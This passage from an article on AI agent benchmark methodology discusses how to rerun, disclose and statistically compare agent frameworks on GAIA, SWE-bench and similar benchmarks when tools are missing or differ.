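| 1 | 47 of 53 | 44 of 53 | Best of three attempts |
| 2 | 65 of 86 | 65 of 86 | None |
| 3 | 16 of 26 | 15 of 26 | Runs from more than one test campaign |
| All | 128 of 165 (77.6%) | 124 of 165 (75.2%) | |

To make the correction, the Leni team regraded all 803 of its stored validation runs with GAIA's official scoring method. The new grades matched all 218 existing ones. For every question, the team then counted only the last completed attempt with the final configuration. Counting the best attempt at each question would have given a score of 83.0%.

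The paper calls this rule "pre-specified", but the team had already collected the runs, so readers can't confirm that it chose the rule before it knew the result. The rule is also slightly generous. It ignores an attempt that an infrastructure failure cut short if an earlier attempt was completed. The 44 for Level 1 is the best of Leni's four complete runs, and the more usual 43 would lower the overall score slightly, to 74.5%. Anyone can test other rules because the company has released its run records, including a weaker Level 2 run with an older configuration and two Level 1 runs that infrastructure failures disrupted.

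The team also released its check for leaked answers, which gave the lower bound of 70.9%. The check flagged 25 of the 803 runs, covering 12 questions, because they contained the address of a known copy of GAIA material. In nearly all of these runs, the address appeared only in a list of search results. A reader who thinks the lower bound is too strict can inspect the flagged runs and decide which ones to count.

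Outsiders can recalculate Leni's score, but they can't rerun the agent because the company did not publish its prompts, its specialist models, the sampling settings or the exact version of its framework's code. To recalculate the scores that JoyAgent copied, or to rerun the agents that produced them, outsiders would first have to go back to the earlier papers.

### Why a weak baseline needs extra care

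A low baseline makes the paper that reports it look better. In all the GAIA reruns described earlier, the other team's system scored below its published result and the new paper's own framework came out ahead. This can happen without dishonesty. If a team's own framework loses speech transcription, the team will probably notice the low score and fix the problem, but it has less reason to investigate when a competitor's framework does badly.

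Suppose the new framework in the hypothetical paper scores 58%. If the table shows only the rerun baseline score of 55.2%, the new framework leads by 2.8 points. If the table also includes the reported baseline score of 60.0%, readers can see that the new framework beats the rerun but not the reported result.

The choice of comparison can affect a reported gain even more than a fault can. On SpreadsheetBench, Leni scored 91.25%. That is 11.0 points above the public leaderboard's score for the same main model with a three-line prompt, but only 1.5 points above Leni's own framework without its final spreadsheet check. The Leni paper reports both comparisons and concludes that the check contributes little. A paper that reported only the first comparison could have credited the check with all 11 points.

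Wang and colleagues built one of their baselines by pasting the AgentSPEX workflow into the prompt of a simple agent and letting it decide how to follow the steps. On ELAIPBench, which tests understanding of research papers, this agent scored 33.8%, the same model with a single prompt and no workflow scored 37.2%, and AgentSPEX scored 43.7%. The simple agent might have done better with a prompt written for it, so AgentSPEX's 9.9-point lead over it is not very informative. Wang and colleagues rightly emphasise the 6.5-point lead over the stronger, single-prompt baseline.

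Teams can reduce the problem by debugging the baseline as carefully as their own system and by sending their results to the baseline's developers before publication. The developers can often spot a bad installation quickly, and they may also help directly, as EvoMAC's developers did by supplying their own code for MASLab.

### The rollout card

Masters and colleagues propose that papers publish a "rollout card" with each score, where a "rollout" is a run. The card contains the saved runs, the scoring rules, a list of what each score leaves out, and a note of any limits on what the team could release.

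The saved runs use a standard set of files:

```
manifest.json       details of the run, format version, file hashes
events.jsonl        what happened, in order, with times
nodes.jsonl         tasks and subtasks, who had them, their status
edges.jsonl         which tasks depended on which
annotations.jsonl   extra notes, such as benchmark data or redactions
mutations.jsonl     each change, with old value, new value and reason
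blobs/              large items (over 64 KB by default)
```

The events include messages, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. Task failures are recorded as status changes, so a crash should not disappear from the data. This addresses a problem found in the same paper's audit of 50 repositories, none of which showed failed runs beside the score. The main logs are also append-only, so software can add a correction as a new row but must leave the old row in place.

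For each reported number, the card lists the scoring rule, its version or code, its settings and the data it used. It also includes a "drops manifest", which lists the fields and rows the rule read, the runs it excluded, and any detail it merged or discarded. ERGON, an open-source system from the same team, can create part of this manifest automatically by recording which data a scoring script opens. The authors have to describe other losses themselves, such as when a score doesn't account for how long each action took.

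In the earlier example, leaving out 15 crashed GAIA runs raised the score from 54.5% to 60.0%. The drops manifest would list those runs, so a reader could add them back. If some runs failed because a transcription tool returned nothing, the reader could find the empty result in the events file.

The format has no dedicated row field for the versions of installed libraries, although a team could add them to the manifest or the notes. It also can't prevent selective reporting, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge. A team could run its framework five times and publish a complete card for only the best run.

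There is also little evidence yet about how well the format works for teams that use it from the start. Masters and colleagues released 21 sets of cards, all converted from existing public data. Eleven contain full records of multi-step runs, and the others contain less, such as single model replies or only labels and results.

### The Harness Card

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a different document, the "Harness Card", which describes the agent framework instead of its runs. They tested three models with three framework configurations on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Changing the configuration moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, compared with 2.5 to 5.0 points for changing the model. This is a good reason to describe the framework, but it does not show that frameworks generally matter more than models, because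 they deliberately chose models with similar abilities.

The card has seven parts. The last column of the table shows how Zhang and colleagues filled it in for their most elaborate configuration.

| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Runtime, sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits, how the evaluation starts | Docker; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Tool list, style of descriptions, how the framework selects tools, error format, errors it retries, tools hidden from the model | Task-relevant tools; minimal descriptions; structured errors |
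| Context | Length limit, order, summaries, retrieval, memory, caching | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; keyword search for five relevant ones |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries, escalation, delegation, return to earlier states | Three attempts; can go back three saved states |
| Observability | Logs, format of saved runs, checkpoints, whether others can audit failures | Full logs; ten saved states |
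| Verification | Answer extraction, format checks, self-checks, tests, detection of unusual behaviour, final check | Self-checks; full output checks; detection of repeated actions and contradictions |
| Governance | Permissions, allowed and blocked actions, side effects, handling of secrets, human approval | Mainly a list of permitted tools |

MASLab's version of OWL-Roleplaying had fewer retries and a simplified memory. Comparing a card like this for each version would have made those differences obvious.

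The example is less useful for finding a missing tool. Both it and the longer specification in the paper's appendix refer to "task-relevant tools" without naming any. A second team could not use that description to rebuild the configuration or to notice that a tool had stopped working.

Even a complete tool list on a Harness Card might not reveal a broken tool, because the card does not require library versions. A framework that uses MarkItDown would have the same card before and after the release that removed transcription from the standard installation. Readers can use the card to understand differences in design, but they need a lock file or container image to see what a team installed.

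### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist adds

Zhu and colleagues wrote their checklist for people who build benchmarks, but several items also apply to reruns. Besides stating tool versions and stopping when an outside service fails, a team should stay within rate limits, clear leftover data before each task, and keep the answers where the agent can't reach them. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast GPU code, once left correct answers in GPU memory, where agents could read them.

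The reporting items include open data and evaluation code, a measure of statistical significance, guidance on interpreting the result, suitable baselines, and evidence of how much any known flaw affects the score. For a missing transcription tool, the $k/165$ limit provides that evidence.

A very simple baseline can be worth including. An agent that returned empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did. A team that reran only the GPT-4o agent could have reproduced its score accurately without noticing that it meant very little.

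All ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had weaknesses in their reporting, and eight did not acknowledge flaws in their design or code.

### A short disclosure list

Few teams will fill in all three of these standards for every baseline. A shorter list covers most of the problems in the cases above:

1. The reported and reproduced scores side by side, as counts and percentages.
2. The commit of the framework's code, meaning the identifier of one exact saved state, and any changes the team made.
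3. The lock file and, if possible, the digest of the container image.
4. The exact model version, the provider, and the dates of the first and last runs.
5. Any tools or hosted services that were missing, broken or replaced.
6. The tasks that these changes affected, by their ID numbers, with the original results on them if available.
7. The number of failed runs, their causes, and how the score counts them.
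8. The number of attempts at each task, including any that the team discarded, and the rule for choosing between them.
9. The grader and its version.
10. Whether the team contacted the original developers, and what they replied.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi give full credit for reporting failures only if a paper names the types of failure, counts them and links them to tasks. A remark that the model often misread screenshots is too vague to qualify. They also ask for the run date, because results labelled "GPT-4o" in two papers may come from different models.

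### A sample statement

The following statement covers the hypothetical framework with a reported score of 60.0% and a rerun score of 55.2%. In this version, the tool is missing because a provider withdrew the speech model it used. All details are invented.

> Framework X scored 60.0% on GAIA validation in its original paper (99 of 165) and 55.2% in our rerun (91 of 165). Both runs allowed one attempt per question and used GAIA's official grader. We ran the authors' code unchanged at commit 3e91c07, with their lock file and the exact model version named in the paper, from 2 to 4 November 2026. The speech-transcription tool failed because the provider has withdrawn its model, and we did not replace it. The original run solved all three questions with audio attachments and ours solved none, so the missing tool explains at most 3 of the 8 lost tasks, or 1.8 of the 4.8 points. On the other 162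 questions, the scores are 59.3% (96) and 56.2% (91). We do not know what caused the remaining difference, which could be chance. Two of our attempts timed out, and we counted both as wrong. We made no other full runs. We sent our logs to the authors on 9 November, and they confirmed that transcription had worked in their run and found no other fault in our installation. The lock file, question IDs, results and redacted logs are in the supplementary material.

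The statement could go in an appendix, but both scores belong in the main results table. Readers often take comparisons straight from the table, and a later paper might copy the lower score without the explanation.

The team should also avoid writing that the original result "failed to reproduce", because it has evidence that one tool was missing and that the remaining gap is small enough to be chance. If the authors had not replied, the team should report that and give the date of the message, but the lack of a reply would not be evidence against the original score.

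If the team can restore the tool, for example by installing MarkItDown's audio libraries, it should do that and rerun the framework. The repaired run then belongs in the table, and the faulty run in the supplementary material.

### Cost, privacy, licences, leaked answers and space

The most common objection is cost, which JoyAgent gave as its reason for copying scores. Cost is a fair reason not to rerun 16 systems, but most of the disclosure list takes almost no extra work, because a team that has run a framework already knows the commit, the dates and the number of attempts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their own list so that a reader could check a paper against it in about an hour.

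Reruns can also be cheaper than expected. Zhang and colleagues ran nine combinations of model and framework on 100 tasks each for $215.79, or at most 24 cents per attempt. Agents that use more expensive models or work for longer can cost far more. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating leading models grows 3-fold to 18-fold each year. If that continues, fewer teams will be able to repeat old experiments, which makes it more important to save the runs while they exist.

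Privacy is a more serious problem because saved runs can include personal data, passwords and private documents. A rollout card can mark its contents as complete, redacted, restricted to approved readers, or reduced to summary data, and gives the reason for anything missing. The Leni team took a similar approach after searching 30,104 user messages for benchmark questions that might have entered its training data. It published the four matches under pseudonyms and offered reviewers the real account details.

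If a team redacts the text of every tool result, readers can't tell a successful transcription from an empty one. The team could record the length of each removed text, so that a length of zero would reveal an empty transcription without exposing what anyone said.

Licences cause a similar problem, because an agent may have copied whole web pages or articles into its logs. A team that can't republish them can give the address, the time of access and a hash of the text. Anyone with their own copy can then check that it matches, but if the page has changed and nobody kept a copy, the text can't be recovered from the hash. Companies may also want to protect their own prompts and models. They can still release answers and grades, as Leni's did, provided they make clear that outsiders can check the score but not rerun the system.

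Publishing runs can also leak answers to future agents. Leni's public records include its final answers, and across all its runs the agent answered 137 of the 165 validation questions correctly. An agent that finds those records online could look up correct answers to most of the benchmark's validation questions. Hugging Face's request to keep GAIA data away from web crawlers should therefore extend to saved runs. A team can publish question IDs and grades openly and put the full logs in a password-protected archive or behind an access request. Restricting the logs makes checking slower and doesn't remove copies that are already online.

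Storage space is rarely a good reason to discard runs. In the cards that Masters and colleagues released, tau-bench runs take up about 91 KB each, and runs of MAESTRO, a much larger collection of multi-agent records, take up about 4 MB each. At those sizes, one pass through GAIA's 165 validation questions would take up 15 to 660 MB. Runs with many screenshots or videos would take up more space, but a team could store each distinct file once and refer to it by its hash.

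## How to compare systems whose tools differ

A team can disclose everything about a reproduced baseline and still make a poor comparison. If only one of two systems can transcribe speech, the gap between their scores reflects the missing tool as well as the two designs. Whether that is a problem depends on what the team wants to find out.

### Models, complete systems and robustness

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, separate three questions that an agent benchmark can answer. (They are not the team behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.)

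- Which model does better inside the same framework?
- Which complete system does better, when each brings its own framework and tools?
- Does either result hold when conditions change?

They ask evaluators to declare a "candidate boundary" and a "condition policy" in advance. The candidate boundary defines which components make up the candidate being compared. The condition policy specifies whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed, is matched, or varies on purpose. Any other difference between the runs is a confound, because it, rather than the candidate, could explain the result.

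A missing tool weakens a comparison of models. Suppose a team runs one model in October with working transcription and another in November, after the speech service has closed. The second model may score lower only because it had no way to transcribe the recordings. If transcription is broken for both models, the comparison is still fair, but it only shows which model does better without it.

In a comparison of complete systems, a missing tool may be part of the result. A framework whose developers never built an audio tool should fail the audio tasks, just as it would for a user. But if the developers did build one and the team rerunning the benchmark didn't install it, the team has tested a different system from the one the developers designed. A retired speech model is harder to classify, because its loss matters to someone choosing a system today but is not evidence about the quality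 of the published design.

To test robustness, a team keeps the system fixed and changes something around it. For example, it could run a framework once with its speech service available and once with it blocked, and report both scores. Under Zhu and colleagues' scheme, this is a robustness test only if the team has declared the speech service to be outside the system. If the service is part of the system, blocking it creates a different system.

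This position paper has no experiments, and it leaves evaluators to decide which outside services count as part of a system. For a rerun, the tool list from the paper being reproduced is a sensible default.

### Two frameworks that rank two models in opposite order

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows how much the framework can affect scores. Its *GAIA Benchmark* page lists scores on the 165 validation questions, and its pages on *HF Open Deep Research*, *Claude Opus 4 (May 2025)*, *Claude-3.7 Sonnet (February 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* identify the frameworks that produced them. "High" in the table means a larger reasoning budget.

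| Model | Open Deep Research (%) | HAL Generalist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0 | 56.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 35.8 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 High | 25.5 | 68.5 |
| o4-mini Low | 47.9 | 58.2 |
| o4-mini High | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5 | 36.4 |

Claude Opus 4 solved 34 more questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Open Deep Research but 43 fewer in HAL Generalist. Each score comes from one run, but these gaps are far larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same setup. The scores for o4-mini High in the two frameworks differ by only two questions.

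Kapoor and colleagues, who built the leaderboard, describe Open Deep Research as a research agent with web search and HAL Generalist as a multi-purpose agent that uses the same general tools on every benchmark. The frameworks differ in prompts and control logic as well as tools, so the scores can't show how much the tools contributed.

Some of the low scores seem to result from technical faults. With high reasoning, Opus 4 rose from 30.3% to 64.8% in HAL Generalist, which is surprising because Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons across their benchmarks. In Open Deep Research, Opus 4.1 without high reasoning scored 28.5%, half its predecessor's score. A mismatch between the model and the framework, for example in how the framework reads tool calls, seems more likely than such a large loss of ability. Anyone can check this in the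 leaderboard's run logs.

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard framework for that benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Harness Card, cite these figures from a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. This 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point range of scores among the six leading models in SEAL.

However, Anthropic builds both Claude Code and the model, so other models might gain less from the same switch. Zhu and colleagues warn against using such a product as the common framework for comparing models, because a rival model's score would then partly measure how well it fits software built for another model. Network access may also have differed between the two runs, and it made a large difference for some models in Cursor's tests on this benchmark.

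Morph's page also reports a direct test of one tool, a search agent called WarpGrep, which raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across several models. Zhang and colleagues say that adding it reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and take this as evidence that tools affect models differently. But if both models had the tool, gains this similar would change the gap between them by only about 0.1 points. Either the models were almost tied before, or only one of them had WarpGrep in the comparison that reversed their order. In the second case, the reversal shows only that a system with an extra tool can overtake one without it.

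### Splitting the variance

If a team runs several models in several frameworks, it can separate the effects. Let $B(M,F)$ be the score of model $M$ in framework $F$. The variance of all the scores splits into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(B) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_M\big[\bar{B}_M\big]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_F\big[\bar{B}_F\big]}_{\text{framework}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(\text{rest})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

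Here $\bar{B}_M$ is a model's average over the frameworks, and $\bar{B}_F$ is a framework's average over the models. The interaction is what remains after allowing for both averages. It is large when a framework helps one model and hurts another.

The first two rows of the leaderboard table are an extreme case. Averaged over the two frameworks, Opus 4 scored 43.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46.7%. Averaged over the two models, Open Deep Research scored 47.3% and HAL Generalist 43.3%. The model accounts for about 1% of the variance, the framework for 3%, and the interaction for 96%, so which model is better depends on the framework. Kapoor and colleagues report a similar pattern on the web-task benchmark Online Mind2Web, where Claude models did better in the Browser-Use framework and OpenAI models in SeeAct.

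Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea when they tested framework configurations on SWE-bench Verified. Each score in the table is an average of two runs.

| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal configuration has no retries, no checks on the agent's work, and no way to shorten a long conversation. The improved configuration shortens long conversations, uses briefer tool descriptions, and retries after tool failures. The full configuration also checks each step, monitors for repeated actions, and can return to an earlier state.

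By the formula above, the framework accounts for 88% of the variance in this table, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. Zhang and colleagues report that the variance between frameworks for a given model is on average 7.8 times the variance between models in a given framework. Both variances in this ratio include the interaction.

The formula doesn't separate out chance, which matters for the model variance and the interaction because both are small. The variation between repeated runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 issues implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 2.8 points for an average of two runs on 100 issues. Even if the three models were equally good and responded identically to the frameworks, chance alone would be expected to produce a model variance of 0.3 to 1.8 squared percentage points and an interaction of 0.5 to 3.6. The observed values, 0.6 and 1.8,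 fall within these ranges.

The framework's variance, 16.7, is much too large to be due to chance. This test is therefore good evidence that the configuration matters, but not that the three models differ or that frameworks change how they rank. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons of two models across two configurations, but the models are so close that chance could have produced those reversals.

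### Does the framework matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that when models have similar abilities, the framework often matters more than the model on long tasks. Their test was almost bound to find this, because it compared very similar models under configurations that ranged from minimal to elaborate. They acknowledge that their definition of "similar abilities" is informal and based on leaderboard scores, which also depend on frameworks.

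Comparing a wider range of models leads to a different conclusion. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the planner-executor framework scored 22.6% on Level 1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 84.9% with GPT-5.5. That 62-point difference is more than twice the largest gap between frameworks in the study. Zhang and colleagues exclude such unequal models, so this result does not refute their claim, but it shows how much the claim depends on that exclusion.

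Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested models with 35 billion to 397 billion parameters. Their agent had to find and run a specialised scientific model, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. For each of four tasks, they ran 432 configurations five times each, covering every combination of model size, time limit, reasoning mode, instructions for checking the answer, and information about the specialised model.

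The information had the largest effect, ahead of model size and time. But it ranged from nothing to a full recipe for the task, so the size of the effect again reflects the range the researchers chose. There is probably no general answer to whether the framework or the model matters more.

They also found that asking the agent to check its answer hardly changed how much checking it did, while giving it a dedicated checking tool changed this a great deal. A written instruction may therefore be a poor substitute for a missing tool. In 42% of cases, repeated runs of the same configuration disagreed on whether the agent finished. They recommend about five runs per configuration.

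To measure how much the model and the framework each contribute to its results, a team needs to run at least two models in each of at least two frameworks, with the same tasks, machines, grader and stopping rules. To measure a tool's contribution, the team can instead run one model in each framework with and without the tool.

### One system with transcription and one without

Suppose systems A and B use the same model, but only A can transcribe speech. On GAIA validation, A solves 100 of the 165 questions and B solves 96. Three questions have recordings, and A solves all three while B solves none. The table shows the results that four ways of handling this tool difference might produce. All the counts are invented and ignore random variation.

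| Comparison | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 100 of 165 | 96 of 165 | 4 |
| Restore B's tool | 100 of 165 | 98 of 165 | 2 |
| Remove A's tool | 97 of 165 | 96 of 165 | 1 |
| Give both a shared toolkit | 95 of 165 | 97 of 165 | −2 |
| Score only questions without recordings | 97 of 162 | 96 of 162 | 1 |

**Restoring B's tool** favours neither system and shows how they compare as their developers intended, provided B originally had an audio tool. If it never had one, adding one favours B, because B gets credit for something its developers did not build. The team also has to choose the tool and write its description, so it should label the result "B with transcription added".

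**Removing A's tool** is an option when nobody can restore B's, for example because a company has withdrawn the speech model. The comparison then shows which system does better without transcription, but it favours B because A loses a tool it was designed to use. If A's planner still assigns work to the missing audio agent, the team would also have to remove the instructions that mention that agent, which changes A further.

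Removing tools can also help an agent. Zhang and colleagues cite a case at the web-hosting company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. If A improved without its audio tool, the comparison would no longer measure only the value of transcription.

**Scoring only the questions without recordings** needs no new runs if both teams have results for each question. It compares the systems on the rest of the benchmark, and favours B by leaving out questions that only A can handle. In this example, the result is the same as when A's tool is removed, but it would differ if A also used transcription on other questions or if the tool's description affected other answers.

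The team should choose the questions from GAIA's records before it looks at the scores. If it dropped every question on which B reported a tool error, it might also drop hard questions that B would have failed anyway. The team should also keep the full score in the table. Otherwise, a system could look as good as its rivals because the comparison leaves out what it can't do.

Giving every system the same toolkit shows which one uses those tools better, but it favours the system whose own tools are most like the shared ones. In MASLab, for instance, the team's own agent was built on the shared toolkit and did better than a simplified version of OWL.

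Sharing a toolkit is even harder if the systems use different models. Zhu and colleagues point out that in OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls, a tool's description must mark every parameter as required, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of a common format for such descriptions. A tool with free-form options may need a separate description for each model, or a simpler one that works for both.

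Tools with the same name can also return different results. In Starace's study, the shared search tool sent each model's queries to the search service of that model's provider, so comparing those models partly means comparing search engines. Using a fixed collection of documents, like the one in the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, avoids this problem.

**Running every combination** means testing both systems with and without transcription. The first three rows of the table already contain these four results. Transcription adds three questions to A's score and two to B's. A leads by two questions if both systems have the tool and by one if neither does. The tool therefore accounts for two questions of A's original four-question lead if the team adds it to B, or three if the team removes it from A. This design favours neither system, although the team still has to decide which audio tool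 to give B.

But chance can easily hide such small effects. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, as in the GAIA tests by Mustahsan and colleagues, each of the four setups would need about ten full runs before a three-question difference exceeded the 95% limit for chance. Those runs would total 6,600 attempts and cost roughly $12,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average.

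Repeating only the three questions with recordings is much cheaper. Running each one ten times in each of the four setups would take 120 attempts and cost about $220. A few full runs could then test whether the tool has a large effect on other questions.

### Does a shared toolkit handicap a specialised system?

Developers can reasonably object to a shared toolkit. Suppose A's own audio tool returns the time each word was spoken, and A's planner uses those times to find the right part of a long recording. If the shared tool returns only plain text, A may fail questions it could answer with its own tool.

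Comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues suggest that such losses can be large. On CORE-Bench Hard, a framework built for the benchmark beat their general-purpose framework in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a specialised coding framework beat it in 11 of 12. The general-purpose framework cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons. These comparisons were between whole frameworks, so tools may account for only part of the difference.

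Zhu and colleagues answer the objection by proposing separate rankings, one for models in a fixed framework and one for complete systems that keep their own tools. The same idea works for A and B. A leads by four questions when each system uses its own tools, and trails by two when both use the shared toolkit. The first result is more useful to someone choosing a system to use, and the second to a researcher who wants to reuse one system's control logic with other tools, so an average of the two would not suit either purpose.

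Reporting both results is a good solution, but the shared toolkit may still favor one system. B's two-question lead might disappear with a different shared toolkit. The team can reduce this problem by letting both groups of developers adapt their prompts to the shared toolkit before the test, with the same limit on time or spending.

A shared toolkit also goes out of date. A leaderboard that used MASLab's original toolkit would have had to replace its audio tool in 2026, and the new scores might not be comparable with the old ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend running a few of the same systems on both versions of the toolkit. The maintainers have to do this while the old tool still works. If all the scores shift by a similar amount and the order stays the same, the two sets of results can be presented as one linked series. Otherwise they need separate rankings.

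### A baseline that had different tools

Systems in a study can end up with different tools even when the plan calls for identical ones. Starace's pre-registered plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* specified the same tools for all three frameworks. In the runs, the ReAct baseline had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it lacked their text editor.

Every comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the agent's design with the effect of its tools. This includes the study's most striking result, Planner-Actor-Rater's lead of up to 28 points over ReAct with Claude Opus on Level 2. In that setting, the two frameworks with matching tools differed by less than 5 points.

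The same problem affects the study's tool-call counts. On Level 2, ReAct made an average of 22.0 tool calls per run, compared with 8.8 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 for planner-executor. The gap could mean that planning makes an agent more efficient, but it could also come from the tools. A browser may need separate calls to open a page, scroll and follow a link, while a search tool can return several results at once.

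Starace reports the problem and calls the comparison between Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-executor clean. That comparison shows one clear effect of design. On Level 1 with Claude Haiku, planner-executor scored well below Planner-Actor-Rater, and their confidence intervals did not overlap.

To separate the effects of design and tools in the other comparisons, we would need to run ReAct with the search tool and text editor, which would take 417 runs for each model. Without those runs, we can't tell from the study how much of ReAct's deficit came from having no separate planning step.

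### Testing two systems on the same tasks

After equalizing the tools, or deciding that the difference should count, the team still has to check whether chance could explain the gap in scores. If both systems attempted the same questions, McNemar's test is more sensitive than a comparison of their overall scores. It uses only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong.

For A and B as found, the results might look like this:

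| | B solved | B failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solved | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| A failed | 6 | 59 | 65 |
| Total | 96 | 69 | 165 |

The 90 questions that both solved and the 59 that both failed say nothing about which system is better. On the other 16, A won ten and B won six. If the systems were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. Let $b$ and $c$ be the numbers of questions that only A and only B solved. If these differ, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

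$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For a split of ten to six, $p$ is 0.45, so chance could easily explain A's lead. If A had won four questions and B none, the lead would still be four questions, but $p$ would be 0.125. When one system wins every disagreement, it needs at least six wins for $p$ to fall below 0.05.

Three audio questions therefore can't reach that threshold on their own. But if the team can see in the logs that B received no transcript, it already knows why B failed those questions and doesn't need a significance test for them.

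Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior as Code*, used this test on GAIA. Their system, ABCAgent, writes a program for a task and reuses it for similar ones. They compared it with an agent based on Claude Code that decides each step as it goes. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The step-by-step agent scored 76.4% and ABCAgent 72.7%, a difference of six questions ($p = 0.377$).

Only one split fits these figures. Both agents solved 107 questions, the step-by-step agent alone solved 19, ABCAgent alone solved 13, and neither solved 26. Since the agents differed on 32 questions, one would have needed a lead of at least 14 for a $p$ below 0.05.

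Qi and colleagues write that ABCAgent "matches" the step-by-step agent on GAIA. A safer claim is that the test did not show a difference. A 95% interval calculated from the split extends from a 3-point lead for ABCAgent to a 10-point lead for the step-by-step agent. To show that the two are about equally good, the team would have had to set an acceptable margin in advance, such as 3 points, and collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within it. Qi and colleagues themselves caution in their discussion of limitations that a non-significant result on a small benchmark is not evidence of no effect.

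The test can detect a large enough difference. On tau2-bench, ABCAgent solved 71.9% of the 114 telecom tasks in all four attempts, while the comparison agent solved 47.4% ($p = 0.0001$).

Variation between runs makes the GAIA result even less certain. The two agents' results differed on 19.4% of the questions. In another test, ABCAgent attempted 129 variants of Level 1 questions twice, with related questions in a different order each time, and its own results also differed on 19.4% of them. The comparison is only rough, because the variants are different questions and ABCAgent's reuse of programs makes it sensitive to their order.

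A paired test also can't correct for a tool that fails in only one system. ABCAgent's programs can pass a difficult step to a language model. These calls failed 2,231 times, more than half because of timeouts, and each failure returned an empty result. Qi and colleagues note that this would, if anything, have lowered ABCAgent's GAIA score. McNemar's test counts a question lost to a failed call like any other lost question, so a small $p$ would not show that the better-scoring system had the better design.

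If each system has several attempts at every question, the team shouldn't enter them in the table as if they were separate questions. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so this would make the result look more certain than it is. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which has three attempts per question, uses a better method. It draws a random sample of questions, with repeats allowed, keeps all the attempts at each question together, and calculates every framework's score on the same sample. It repeats this 5,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the score differences between frameworks as the confidence interval.
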